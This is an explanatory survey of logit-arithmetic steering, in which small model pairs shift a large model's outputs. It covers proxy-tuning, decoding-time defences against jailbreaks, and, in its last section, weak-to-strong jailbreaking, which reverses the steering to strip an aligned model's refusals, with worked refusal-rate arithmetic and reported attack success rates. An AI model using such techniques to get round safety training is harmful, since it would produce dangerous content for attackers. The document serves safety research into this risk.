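# Small models that steer large ones, and whether misalignment is as cheap as alignment

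## How a small model can steer a large one

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, estimating which piece is likely to come next. Logit arithmetic is a family of methods that change what a model writes by adding and subtracting the estimates of several models at each step, without changing the model itself. In the version described here, a large model runs alongside two small ones, which are identical except that one has had extra training in some behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. Adding the difference between the small models' estimates (trained minus untrained) to the large model's estimates makes the large model more likely to show the trained behaviour, and subtracting it makes that behaviour less likely.

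Researchers developed the method because training a small model costs much less than training a large one. Because the method also allows subtraction, it raises a safety question. If a cheap small model can make a large one behave safely, an equally cheap one may be able to remove that behaviour, and undoing a model's alignment would then cost no more than producing it.

### Tokens, logits and kinds of model

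Text enters and leaves a language model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands of them or more. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these raw scores are the logits. A logit is not a probability. It can be negative, and the logits for a whole vocabulary do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then:

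P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit changes nothing, because the extra factor of exp(5) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Adding d to one token's logit multiplies the ratio between that token's probability and any other token's by exp(d). The whole method relies on this link between adding logits and multiplying probabilities.

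Decoding is the loop that turns the probabilities into text. The program computes the logits, converts them to probabilities, picks a token (at random in proportion to the probabilities, or always the most likely one), appends it to the text and repeats. Training sets the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine which logits it computes. Changing the logits during decoding changes the text without changing the weights.

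Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model contains a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to answer questions or refuse bad requests. Given a question, it may continue with another question. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces an aligned model. "Aligned" has broader meanings in the philosophy of AI, but here it refers only to the result of this further training. A common form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and the language model then learns to write answers that earn a high reward.

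Many of the early experiments used Meta's Llama 2, a family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each available in a base and an aligned "chat" form. Llama 2 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 is a hosted model that runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface that returns only what the provider chooses. The distinction matters because logit arithmetic requires the large model's scores for the next token, in a vocabulary that the small models share or that someone can match to theirs.

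### The formula

At each step of decoding, all three models read the same text so far and each produces its logits. The steered logits are:

z(steered) = z(large) + α × ( z(small tuned) − z(small untuned) )

The two small models form the guide pair. The number α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the large model writes as it would alone, at α = 1 it receives the small models' difference at face value, and a negative α subtracts the difference. The softmax then gives the probabilities from which the program draws the next token. In terms of probabilities, the same rule reads:

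P(steered) ∝ P(large) × ( P(small tuned) / P(small untuned) )^α

Suppose α = 1 and the extra training made some token three times as likely in the small model. That token's weight in the large model triples, while tokens whose probabilities the training didn't change keep their weights. The program then rescales all the weights to sum to one.

A small model can help a large one that has far more knowledge because whatever the small model's tuned and untuned versions have in common, including most of their gaps in knowledge, cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model puts its probability on place names, but not reliably on the right place. The small untuned model spreads its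 probability over places and the year of birth. Their ratio therefore favours places over years but does little to favour one place over another. The large base model has the facts right but does not keep to the question. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio makes the correct city the most likely answer.

The sum can also be grouped as the small tuned model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models, without changing the output. In this view, a small aligned model gets the benefit of scale.

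Each token requires one run of the large model and two of the small ones. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, measured the overhead for a 32-billion-parameter model with two 1.5-billion-parameter guides. The total rose to 35 billion parameters, which still fitted on the same two graphics processors, and speed fell from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens a second. They attributed most of the slowdown to their prototype, which ran the three models one after another.

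### From machine translation to proxy-tuning

Steering by a difference appeared in machine translation before anyone applied it to chatbots. In *Domain Differential Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2019) adapted a German–English system trained on legal documents to translate medical ones, without any medical translations to learn from. They trained two ordinary language models, one on medical text and one on legal text. At each word, they subtracted the legal model's log-probabilities from the medical model's and added the weighted difference to the translator's. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 13.60 to 16.39. Mixing in the medical model alone raised it only to 13.74. Subtracting the legal model helps because a medical language model differs from a legal translator in many ways unrelated to medicine.

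In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) applied the formula to general text generation, with steering strength as an explicit term. They used an "expert" model with the wanted attribute and an "anti-expert" with the unwanted one to make GPT-2 less toxic and to control whether its text was positive or negative in tone. They also showed that the expert and anti-expert could be smaller than the model they steered, and that the method worked on GPT-3 through an interface that exposed only part of its output.

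Two years later, Mitchell and colleagues arrived at the same equation with a different aim. They wanted to separate what a model gains from its first, broad training from what it gains in the later stage, usually called fine-tuning, so they combined the first stage at one model size with the second stage at another. They named this emulated fine-tuning and supplied the theoretical justification that DExperts had lacked. They called the case of a large base model with small guides up-scaling. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) made up-scaling a practical tool under the name proxy-tuning, and reported that a pair of 7-billion-parameter guides closed 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version.

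Later work has applied the formula to many other problems. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses it on models whose training data extends past the date they are supposed to forecast from. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) works in bytes so that the models can have different vocabularies, and steers a Llama model with a guide pair from another developer's family. Zhang and colleagues used a small model trained for long step-by-step reasoning to elicit such reasoning from a large one, with an average gain of 21.5% over the large model alone. By September 2026, small-model guidance was an established line of research, and *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) listed proxy-tuning among its early approaches.

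### Why the difference carries the behaviour

The justification starts from a standard description of alignment training. Let x be a prompt, y a complete response and r(x, y) the reward for that response. Let π₀ be the model before the training and π the model after it, so that π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model answers x with y. Training seeks a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

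maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over responses sampled from π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, a model can collapse into producing whatever odd text scores well.

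This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by taking the original model and reweighting every response by the exponential of its reward:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Substituting π* into the training objective and collecting terms turns the objective into:

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The term with Z(x) does not depend on π, so the best π is π*, which makes the divergence zero. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this result as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

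Taking logarithms of the solution gives the line on which the steering formula rests:

log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

The log-ratio of a response's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the untuned model equals its reward, apart from the scale β and a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this relation in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train models on human preferences without a separate reward model.

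Suppose a developer has a large base model and wants the aligned version but cannot afford to train it. The aligned version would be the base model reweighted by exp(r/β), but r is not written down explicitly. A small pair that went through the same training contains r implicitly in its log-ratio, so the small pair's ratio can stand in for the missing large one. Multiplying the large base model's probabilities by the small pair's ratio gives the steering formula with α = 1.

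Mitchell and colleagues point out that the argument covers any tuned model, including one that never went through reinforcement learning, because one can always define the reward as the log-ratio, which makes the equations hold. But because the identity holds for every pair of models, it cannot show that a small pair's implied reward resembles the one a large pair would have had. The derivation explains what the difference between the small models means, but experiments are needed to show whether that difference transfers to a larger model.

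The theory also explains what the steering strength means. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed that multiplying the log-ratio by a number λ gives the model that training would have produced with a penalty of β/λ instead of β. They used the steering formula with the large model's own base and aligned versions as the guide pair. Setting λ to 0 gives the untuned model, setting it to 1 gives the aligned one, and larger values correspond to training with a weaker penalty. In their illustration, the text began to lose coherence at λ = 10. Applying a negative λ to the base model gives the distribution that maximises the same reward with its sign reversed.

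### The two approximations

In practice, the method departs from the theory by using a pair of small models instead of large ones, and by applying the ratio token by token instead of to whole responses.

Substituting a small model's changes for a large one's would work perfectly if alignment training changed both models' log-probabilities by the same amounts. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* shows that if the difference between the wanted model and the available one is linear in the logits, some choice of guide models and steering strength recovers the wanted model exactly. Otherwise, an exact match isn't guaranteed. Real models come close enough to meeting these conditions for the method to be useful. When Dou and colleagues plotted 100 frequent words, the differences between their legal and medical translation models roughly tracked the differences between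 the two language models. In the DExperts tests of tone, guides built from the smallest GPT-2 made 94.6% of continuations of neutral prompts positive, compared with 94.5% for guides as large as the steered model. On prompts that pulled strongly toward a negative tone, the larger guides made 36% of continuations positive, compared with 32% for the smallest.

Harder behaviours transfer less completely. Zhang and colleagues' guide recovered 45% of the improvement that a 32-billion-parameter model gained from direct training on a thousand reasoning examples, and 30% of the improvement from training on 800,000. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports that a small model can align a much larger one well by scoring its candidate tokens, often with fewer interventions than a guide of matching size needs. The paper infers that small models contain enough information about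 which way to steer. Choosing a guide is still partly trial and error. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) studies a related method in which an aligned guide proposes tokens whenever the base model is uncertain. It found that heavy intervention was associated with worse performance, and it describes predicting which guides suit which base models, without fully testing every combination, as an open problem.

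The theory reweights complete responses, but computing Z(x) would mean summing over every response the model could write. In practice, the program rescales the probabilities at each token instead, which can give different results. Suppose two opening words look equally good, but one leads to continuations that the guide pair strongly favours. Reweighting whole responses would make that opening more likely than the other, whereas rescaling token by token has no direct way to take the later text into account.

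The damage is smaller than it looks, for a reason that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out. In a model trained to the optimum, the log-ratio for a single token contains more than that token's own reward:

β log( π*(token) / π₀(token) ) = immediate reward + value after the token − value before it

"Value" here means the total reward the model can expect from that point on, minus the drift penalty. Each token's ratio therefore already reflects some of the reward expected from later tokens. With a small guide pair, though, that expectation assumes the small model writes the rest. If the large model would continue differently, the ratio favors or penalizes the token based on a continuation the large model would not write.

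Liu, Guo and colleagues' experiments isolate this approximation because they use the large pair itself as the guide, not a smaller substitute. Models steered at decoding time behaved very similarly to models retrained from scratch at the matching penalty, which suggests that using a small guide carries the larger risk of error.

### A worked example with two tokens

To see how steering affects refusals, suppose that after a harmful request the next token can only be one that starts a refusal or one that starts an answer. The refusal token's logit minus the answer token's logit is then the log-odds of refusing, log( p / (1 − p) ), where p is the probability of refusal. The log-odds are zero when p is 50%, positive when p is higher and negative when it is lower. Steering adds a positive or negative number to these log-odds. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

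Suppose the small untuned model refuses 30% of the time (log-odds of −0.85) and the small aligned model refuses 95% of the time (log-odds of 2.94). The guide pair's difference in log-odds is then 3.79. This means training raised the small model's odds of refusing from 3:7 to 19:1, a factor of about 44.

| Large model before steering | Log-odds | Change applied | New log-odds | Refusals after steering |
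|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, refuses 30% | −0.85 | +3.79 (strength 1) | 2.94 | 95% |
| Base, refuses 10% | −2.20 | +3.79 (strength 1) | 1.59 | 83% |
| Aligned, refuses 98% | 3.89 | −3.79 (strength 1) | 0.10 | about 52% |
| Aligned, refuses 98% | 3.89 | −5.69 (strength 1.5) | −1.80 | 14% |
| Aligned, refuses 99.9% | 6.91 | −3.79 (strength 1) | 3.12 | 96% |
| Aligned, refuses 99.9% | 6.91 | −5.69 (strength 1.5) | 1.22 | 77% |

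Adding the difference to a large base model raises its refusal rate from 30% to 95%, which matches the small aligned model. Subtracting it from a large aligned model lowers the rate from 98% to about 52% at strength 1 and to 14% at strength 1.5. The guide pair is the same in both cases, and the person running the calculation chooses whether to add or subtract the difference.

The result depends just as much on how often the large model refuses before steering. If its own alignment training raised its refusal rate from 30% to 98%, that is a shift of 4.74 in log-odds, more than the 3.79 the small pair supplies at strength 1. Subtracting the small pair's difference once therefore undoes four fifths of the large model's shift. A strength of 1.25 would undo all of it, and anything higher would push refusals below the base model's rate. A large model that refuses 99.9% of the time would still refuse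 96% of the time after the same subtraction at strength 1. The rates 98% and 99.9% are 3.0 apart in log-odds, which is most of the small pair's shift, even though they look almost alike in a table of test scores.

A wider margin requires greater strength, which multiplies everything in the guide pair's difference, including noise and quirks of style. When Liu, Han and colleagues raised the strength from 0.2 to 2.0 in the benign direction on a test of misleading questions, truthfulness kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at a strength of 0.4 and then fell as the model declined to answer more often.

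The example also covers only the first token, while a real response runs to hundreds. A model that has begun to answer can still stop and refuse, so 52% at the first token does not mean that the model would answer 48% of harmful requests. The formula applies again at each later token, using the large model's margin at that token.

### One guide pair, two directions

DExperts directly tests whether flipping the sign of the steering reverses its effect, using a harmless behaviour. Liu, Sap and colleagues tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 4,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,000 negative ones. They then steered the original with the difference between the two copies, at a strength of +3.2 for a positive tone and −3.2 for a negative one. They chose neutral prompts, which unsteered GPT-2 continued positively half the time. At +3.2, 94% of continuations were positive, compared with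 4% at −3.2. Fluency suffered equally in both directions, with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, rising from 29 without steering to 46.

Steering was no longer symmetric when the prompts were already positive or negative. Steering against negative prompts made 36% of continuations positive, while steering against positive prompts made 64% negative. Human raters saw the same imbalance. Liu, Sap and colleagues suspect that it is easier to turn a positive opening negative than the reverse. Steering equally hard in opposite directions can therefore have unequal effects, and tone is also a simpler matter than refusal. They also acknowledged that their method for removing toxic language could be used to generate hateful text.

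### The argument that misalignment is as cheap as alignment

These observations suggest an argument about cost, which has four premises:

1. The calculation works in both directions. As algebra this is certain. As a claim about refusals in large aligned models it needs experiments, because those models may have margins that a small guide pair cannot overcome at a usable strength.
2. A guide pair that steers away from alignment costs about the same as one that steers toward it. In the test of tone the cost was identical, since a single pair served both purposes.
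3. The steered model keeps its abilities in either direction. A large model that stops refusing but also loses the knowledge and reasoning that made it worth steering would be no bargain for an attacker.
4. Anyone who wants to steer a model in this way can run the calculation, which requires access to the large model's logits and the means to run all three models together.

If all four premises hold, misalignment is as cheap as alignment.

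## Small models that steer a large model toward alignment

The fullest test of a small pair aligning a large model is the proxy-tuning experiment by Liu and colleagues. They steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the 7-billion-parameter base and chat models from the same family, at a steering strength of 1. All three models were already public, so the experiment required no training. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and its scores are outdated, but the experiment is still useful because the steered model can be compared with Meta's own aligned 70B model, which received the full training.

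### Proxy-tuning on Llama 2

Liu and colleagues used four benchmarks. AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended requests. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons won. GSM is a set of arithmetic word problems. ToxiGen gives the model a list of hateful sentences about one of 14 demographic groups, and a classifier judges whether the model's continuation is also hateful. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception. The models answered them both as multiple choice and in their own words.

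| Test | 70B base | 70B steered by 7B pair | 70B directly tuned | 7B aligned model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, comparisons won | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 82.5% | 97% |
| ToxiGen, toxic outputs (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, own words, true and informative | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 81.3% | 121% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 55.9% | 65% |
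| GSM, correct answers | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 23.0% | 53% |

The share of the gap closed is the improvement from steering divided by the improvement from direct tuning. The five shares average about 87%, close to the 88.1% the paper reports, but they vary widely. Steering matched direct tuning on toxicity and nearly matched it on open-ended requests, but it delivered only about half of the improvement in arithmetic. The steered model beat the directly tuned one on open-ended TruthfulQA, which raises the average. Capping each share at 100% would lower it to 83%. The arithmetic shortfall also grew with the size of the steered model, as the same 7B pair closed 77% of the gap for the smaller 13B Llama 2.

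The column for the 7B aligned model matters just as much, because by the same measure that model would close 76% of the gap on its own. It produces no toxic output, so adding the large model can't improve the ToxiGen result. Adding the large model does gain 9 points in arithmetic and between 3 and 6 points on each of AlpacaFarm and the two forms of TruthfulQA. The small model already behaved well by itself, and it is harder to show that the combination also keeps the large model's abilities.

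The low starting scores also make the method look slightly better than it is. A base model wins 3.7% of comparisons on AlpacaFarm largely because it often fails to address the request, and when ToxiGen gives it a list of hateful sentences, it tends to write another. Much of the improvement therefore comes from teaching the large model to answer like an assistant. ToxiGen also doesn't test the guidance against anyone trying to defeat it.

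More surprisingly, the steered model's answers on TruthfulQA were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model, and were almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can damage knowledge that steering preserves.

Steering made the 70B model take about 1.5 times as long to answer, mostly because the three models ran one after another. It changed the large model's preferred token at only 14% to 25% of positions, depending on the test, and most often near the start of an answer. Intervening less often might therefore be faster, but steering only the first few tokens did not work well because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition.

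### Choosing among continuations

In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned, to select the large model's text instead of altering its logits. In their tests on 70B models, the large model extended each of two partial answers in two different ways by 30 tokens. The small pair scored the four results, the best two were kept, and the process repeated until the answers were complete. The score is the log-probability of the text under the tuned small model minus its log-probability under the untuned one, a difference that the theory of alignment training equates with reward.

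The small models score finished text, so they do not need the large model's logits or vocabulary. This means the method also works on hosted models that return only text.

Zhou and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own, and the win rate is corrected for answer length. They used two pairs of 7B guides, Zephyr and Tulu, to steer models that had already been through alignment training. Llama 3 70B Instruct's win rate rose from 34.4% to 37.9% with the Zephyr pair and to 39.1% with the Tulu pair, although the tuned guides scored only 13.2% and 9.5% by themselves. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct rose from 16.0% to about 20% with either pair.

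Ordinary logit arithmetic had almost no effect in the same setting. It moved Llama 2 70B Chat from 16.2% to 15.5% with one pair and to 16.6% with the other, while search raised it to about 19% with either pair. Proxy-tuning's large gains came from turning a base model into an assistant, and an aligned model has already been through that change.

The advantage of search depends on the task. In a smaller test, a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models guided models of up to 8 billion parameters. Search did best at writing summaries, but logit arithmetic did best at making film reviews positive when the experimenters chose its strength well. Zhou and colleagues think this is because tone depends mainly on single words, while the quality of a summary depends on longer stretches of text.

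A simpler procedure gives much of the benefit. When the large model wrote four complete answers and the Zephyr pair picked the best, Llama 3 reached 36.6% and GPT-3.5 reached 19.6%, so nearly all of GPT-3.5's gain came from selection alone. But selection can only choose from text that the large model produces unaided. If the model almost never refuses a certain kind of request, four samples are unlikely to contain a refusal. AlpacaEval does not test for this problem because it measures how helpful answers are, not whether a model declines dangerous requests.

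### Intervening at a few tokens

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) drops both the subtraction and the untuned small model. The large base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, which was 30% or 40% in the main tests. A small aligned model then supplies one word, and the large model continues. The method relies on the tendency of base and aligned models to disagree when the base model is uncertain. On arithmetic problems, when the Llama 2 70B base model gave its most likely token a probability below 10%, the chat version preferred a different token more than 90% of the time.

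Across eleven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the Llama 2 70B base model averaged 33.8% alone and 57.9% with help from the 7B chat model, compared with 56.7% for the directly tuned 70B model. Google's Gemma 2 27B base model rose from 12.4% to 70.3% when guided by a 2B model, compared with 74.4% for its directly tuned version. The small model supplied about one token in ten, and an efficient implementation added 15% to the running time.

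Arithmetic also transferred far better than in the proxy-tuning experiment. Nudging raised Llama 2 70B's score on grade-school math problems from 10.0% to 46.2%, close to the directly tuned model's 48.5%. The two experiments used different prompts, so their scores are not strictly comparable. A plausible reason for the difference is that in nudging, the small model's words mostly set up a step-by-step solution and the large model does the sums, whereas proxy-tuning applies the small pair's preferences at every token, including the numbers.

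Fei and colleagues also ran proxy-tuning, on 200 questions from each benchmark. It averaged 53.2% on Llama 2, compared with 58.0% for nudging. The scores were 61.2% and 70.9% on Gemma 2, and 36.3% and 42.0% on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Averaging the probabilities of the large base model and the small aligned one scored 65.9% on Gemma 2, also better than proxy-tuning. Proxy-tuning still improves base models from newer families a lot, but subtracting an untuned model's predictions from a small aligned model's is not always the best way to use the aligned model.

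GPT-4o rated the nudged models about as safe as the directly aligned ones on a set of safety-critical prompts. For everyday requests, a base model may not need a guide. A fixed prompt with three worked examples produced answers that GPT-4o rated 4.39 out of 5 for Llama 2 and 4.45 for Gemma 2, slightly above nudging's 4.24 and 4.41. On the eleven benchmarks, however, the prompt trailed nudging by 10 to 25 points. Getting a base model to respond like an assistant therefore takes even less work than the small-model methods suggest, and the guide is more useful on tasks that need reasoning.

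*Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces weak-to-strong decoding, in which a 3B aligned model writes the opening of the answer and a large base model writes the rest. As the small model drafts, the large model computes the probability of each drafted token, and it takes over once the average probability over six tokens reaches 80%. The reasoning is that a base model seldom produces a well-aligned opening by itself but readily continues one.

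The 3B model was trained on about 31,000 prompts with preferred and rejected answers, then used to steer three large base models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of answers that a separate scoring model judged less harmful than a reference answer rose from 47.7% to 98.5%. The share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 45.9% to 85.4%, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 2.5% to 23.7%. Coding improved slightly, and arithmetic accuracy barely changed, from 82.3% to 82.5%. The arithmetic prompts already contained four worked examples, so that result shows that the method preserves ability, but not that it draws out ability the base model wasn't already using. Generating each token took between 0.84 and 1.03 times as long as with the base models alone.

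Some of the measured harmlessness may come from the small model's own writing. Its draft could run to 512 tokens, the maximum length of a whole answer on the harmlessness test, and AlpacaEval scores improved as the switching rule left more of the answer to the small model. Song and colleagues also did not compare their results with the developers' aligned versions of the large models. A rough comparison is possible for Llama 3 70B. Weak-to-strong decoding raised its AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 2.5% to 20.1%, and Meta's aligned version scored 34.4% in tests by Zhou and colleagues, so the method closed a little over half of the gap.

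### Guidance that blocks harmful requests

Scores for toxicity and harmlessness on ordinary prompts do not show how a model holds up against someone who wants it to misbehave. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, tested guidance against jailbreaks, which are requests written to get past a model's refusals. Their guide is not a small model. It is a copy of the target at full size, which they trained lightly on the target's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. The method is a close relative of the steering formula:

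P(new) = P(original) + α × ( P(expert) − P(original) )

The method works on probabilities instead of logits, considers only tokens that both models rank highly, and uses a strength of 3. It steers only the first two tokens of the answer, and the original model generates the rest normally.

On Vicuna 7B, a 2023 chatbot with weak safety training, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time without a defence. SafeDecoding cut those rates to between 0% and 9%. Llama 2 7B Chat was harder to attack even undefended, and its highest attack success rate fell from 32% to 0%. SafeDecoding seemed to reduce helpfulness and speed only slightly. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of 10, Vicuna fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2 from 6.38 to 6.07. Generation took 7% longer for Vicuna and 3% longer for Llama 2.

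Those success rates come from searching replies for stock refusal phrases, so a reply that begins with a refusal and then complies still counts as safe. Xu and colleagues found 31 such replies out of 250. However, GPT-4's separate harm ratings support the main result. For the two attacks that had always succeeded on Vicuna, the average ratings fell from 4.7 and 3.6 to 1.1, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

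*SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) again uses a pair of small models, one with safety training and one without. It uses the divergence between the two at each token as a warning signal and to steer the target model toward safer text. The method needs only an auxiliary model of 1 billion parameters, and the paper reports near-zero attack success across several target models with little loss of helpfulness. It also reports running up to 1.5 times faster by combining the guidance with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for a large one to check at once. Speculative decoding speeds up unguided models too, so the speedup offsets the extra computation guidance requires but doesn't show that guidance requires none.

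### Repeats on newer models, and unreliable guides

The published tests of proxy-tuning, search, nudging and weak-to-strong decoding described above all used large models from 2023 and 2024. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeDecoding more recently, on Vicuna, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba released in 2025. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR are automated methods for finding jailbreaks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer. Each cell in the table gives the result without a defence and then with SafeDecoding.

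| Test | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, attack success | 96% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 2% |
| PAIR, attack success | 76% → 4% | 10% → 8% | 26% → 16% |
| AutoDAN, attack success | 86% → 0% | 8% → 2% | 6% → 14% |
| Prefilling with 10 tokens, attack success | 67% → 66% | 50% → 52% | 3% → 12% |
| Prefilling with 40 tokens, attack success | 67% → 66% | 46% → 35% | 3% → 14% |
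| Grade-school arithmetic, accuracy | 21.5% → 10.5% | 81.5% → 68.7% | 93.2% → 82.3% |

SafeDecoding's 2024 results for Vicuna held up against the same kinds of attack. Prefilling, which the original tests did not include, defeated the method almost completely on Vicuna, probably because it guides only two tokens, and by then the response already has a compliant opening. On Qwen3, attacks succeeded more often with SafeDecoding than without it in five of six tests (the table omits prefilling with 20 tokens). A defence can add little to a model that already refuses nearly everything, but that does not explain why SafeDecoding made attacks more successful.

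SafeDecoding lowered MT-Bench scores by only 1% to 5%, but it lowered arithmetic scores by 11 to 13 percentage points in all three models, and Vicuna lost half of its correct answers.

Shen and colleagues then replaced SafeDecoding's expert with others and found what they call "extreme instability". Results varied most on Vicuna, the oldest of the three models. GCG never succeeded on Vicuna with the original expert, but it succeeded 92% of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter expert and 46% of the time with an expert trained on different safety data. On Llama 3.1, however, a small expert did better than the original: 10-token prefilling succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 52% with the original. A guide's size and its results on one model are therefore poor predictors of how well it will work on another. *To Intervene or Not* likewise found that choosing a guide still takes trial and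 error.

When Shen and colleagues varied the strength of the guidance in their own system, no fixed value gave both strong safety and good performance on ordinary tasks. They therefore have the large model first rate how risky the request looks, which sets the strength. An expert model of about 1 billion parameters then intervenes only after its disagreement with the large model has built up over the answer. On Qwen3, this cut the success rate of the PAIR attack from 26% to 8% and left arithmetic accuracy unchanged at 93%. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of 10-token prefilling attacks from 67% to 5%. But it also led to more needless refusals. On harmless requests worded to look suspicious, the share of useful replies fell from 60% to 45% on Qwen3 and from 79% to 65% on Vicuna.

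Methods that act on the opening of a reply may have less effect on reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Zhang and colleagues showed that logit arithmetic can elicit such reasoning from a large model, but they measured problem-solving, not refusals. Qwen3 can reason this way or answer directly, and the scores above do not separate the two modes.

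## Small models that steer a large model away from alignment

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, ran the same calculation in the opposite direction. They started from the aligned 70B version of Llama 2, which answered almost none of the harmful requests in two standard test sets. Their guides were two 7B models, one that refuses such requests and one that no longer does. Once they added the difference between the two, the 70B model answered 99.2% of the requests in one set and all of them in the other. The attacker never trains or alters the large model, and the guides add about 20% to the computation for each query. With a pair of 1.3B guides, which adds 3.7%, the 70B model still answered 74% of the requests in the first set.

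These figures are the main published evidence that steering a model away from alignment takes little compute. However, much of the 99% is due to the small unsafe model that guides the large one, since the small model answers nearly as many harmful requests by itself.

### What the large model added

The two test sets are AdvBench, with 520 harmful instructions, and MaliciousInstruct, with 100 questions. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. They also rated how harmful the answers were using a reward model trained on human preferences, with the sign of its score reversed so that higher means more harmful. GPT-4 rated a random 30% of the answers for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Each table cell gives the AdvBench result first, then the MaliciousInstruct result.

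| Model | Attack success | Reward-model harm score | GPT-4 harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned 70B, not steered | 0.2% / 0% | 0.77 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Unsafe 7B guide alone | 96.5% / 99% | 3.36 / 3.14 | 3.47 / 3.66 |
| Aligned 13B, steered | 99.4% / 99% | 3.85 / 4.29 | 3.84 / 4.09 |
| Aligned 70B, steered | 99.2% / 100% | 3.90 / 4.30 | 4.07 / 4.22 |

The 7B guide already answers without refusing, but steering the 70B model gives the attacker answers that score as more harmful. The same pattern appeared on two broader test sets, SALAD-Bench and SORRY-Bench. Steering the 70B model raised attack success by about three points over the guide alone, while the harm score rose from 2.29 to 3.32 on SALAD-Bench and from 2.37 to 2.97 on SORRY-Bench.

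If that gain came from the large model's knowledge, a larger model should produce a larger gain. Yet the steered 13B and 70B models have almost identical harm scores, and GPT-4 rated the 70B model's answers only 0.1 to 0.2 points higher. Either the test requests can be answered without the 70B model's extra knowledge, or the scores don't reflect that knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues report success rates above 99% on five models from three model families, but three of the five already answered most harmful requests without steering. On AdvBench, Vicuna 13B answered 85% of requests, InternLM 20B answered 92%, and Baichuan2 13B answered 68%. In the main experiment, steering overcame a strong tendency to refuse only in the two Llama 2 models. A brief additional test on Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, gave a success rate above 95% on MaliciousInstruct.

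The 20% and 3.7% overheads were calculated from parameter counts, not measured running times. *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) timed the method on an 8B model with two 1B guides. The guides added a quarter to the parameters but doubled the running time, from 0.70 to 1.39 seconds. Proxy-tuning also slowed a 70B model by more than one would expect from the parameter count. Even doubling the running time adds little compute compared with training a 70B model.

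### How harmful the answers were

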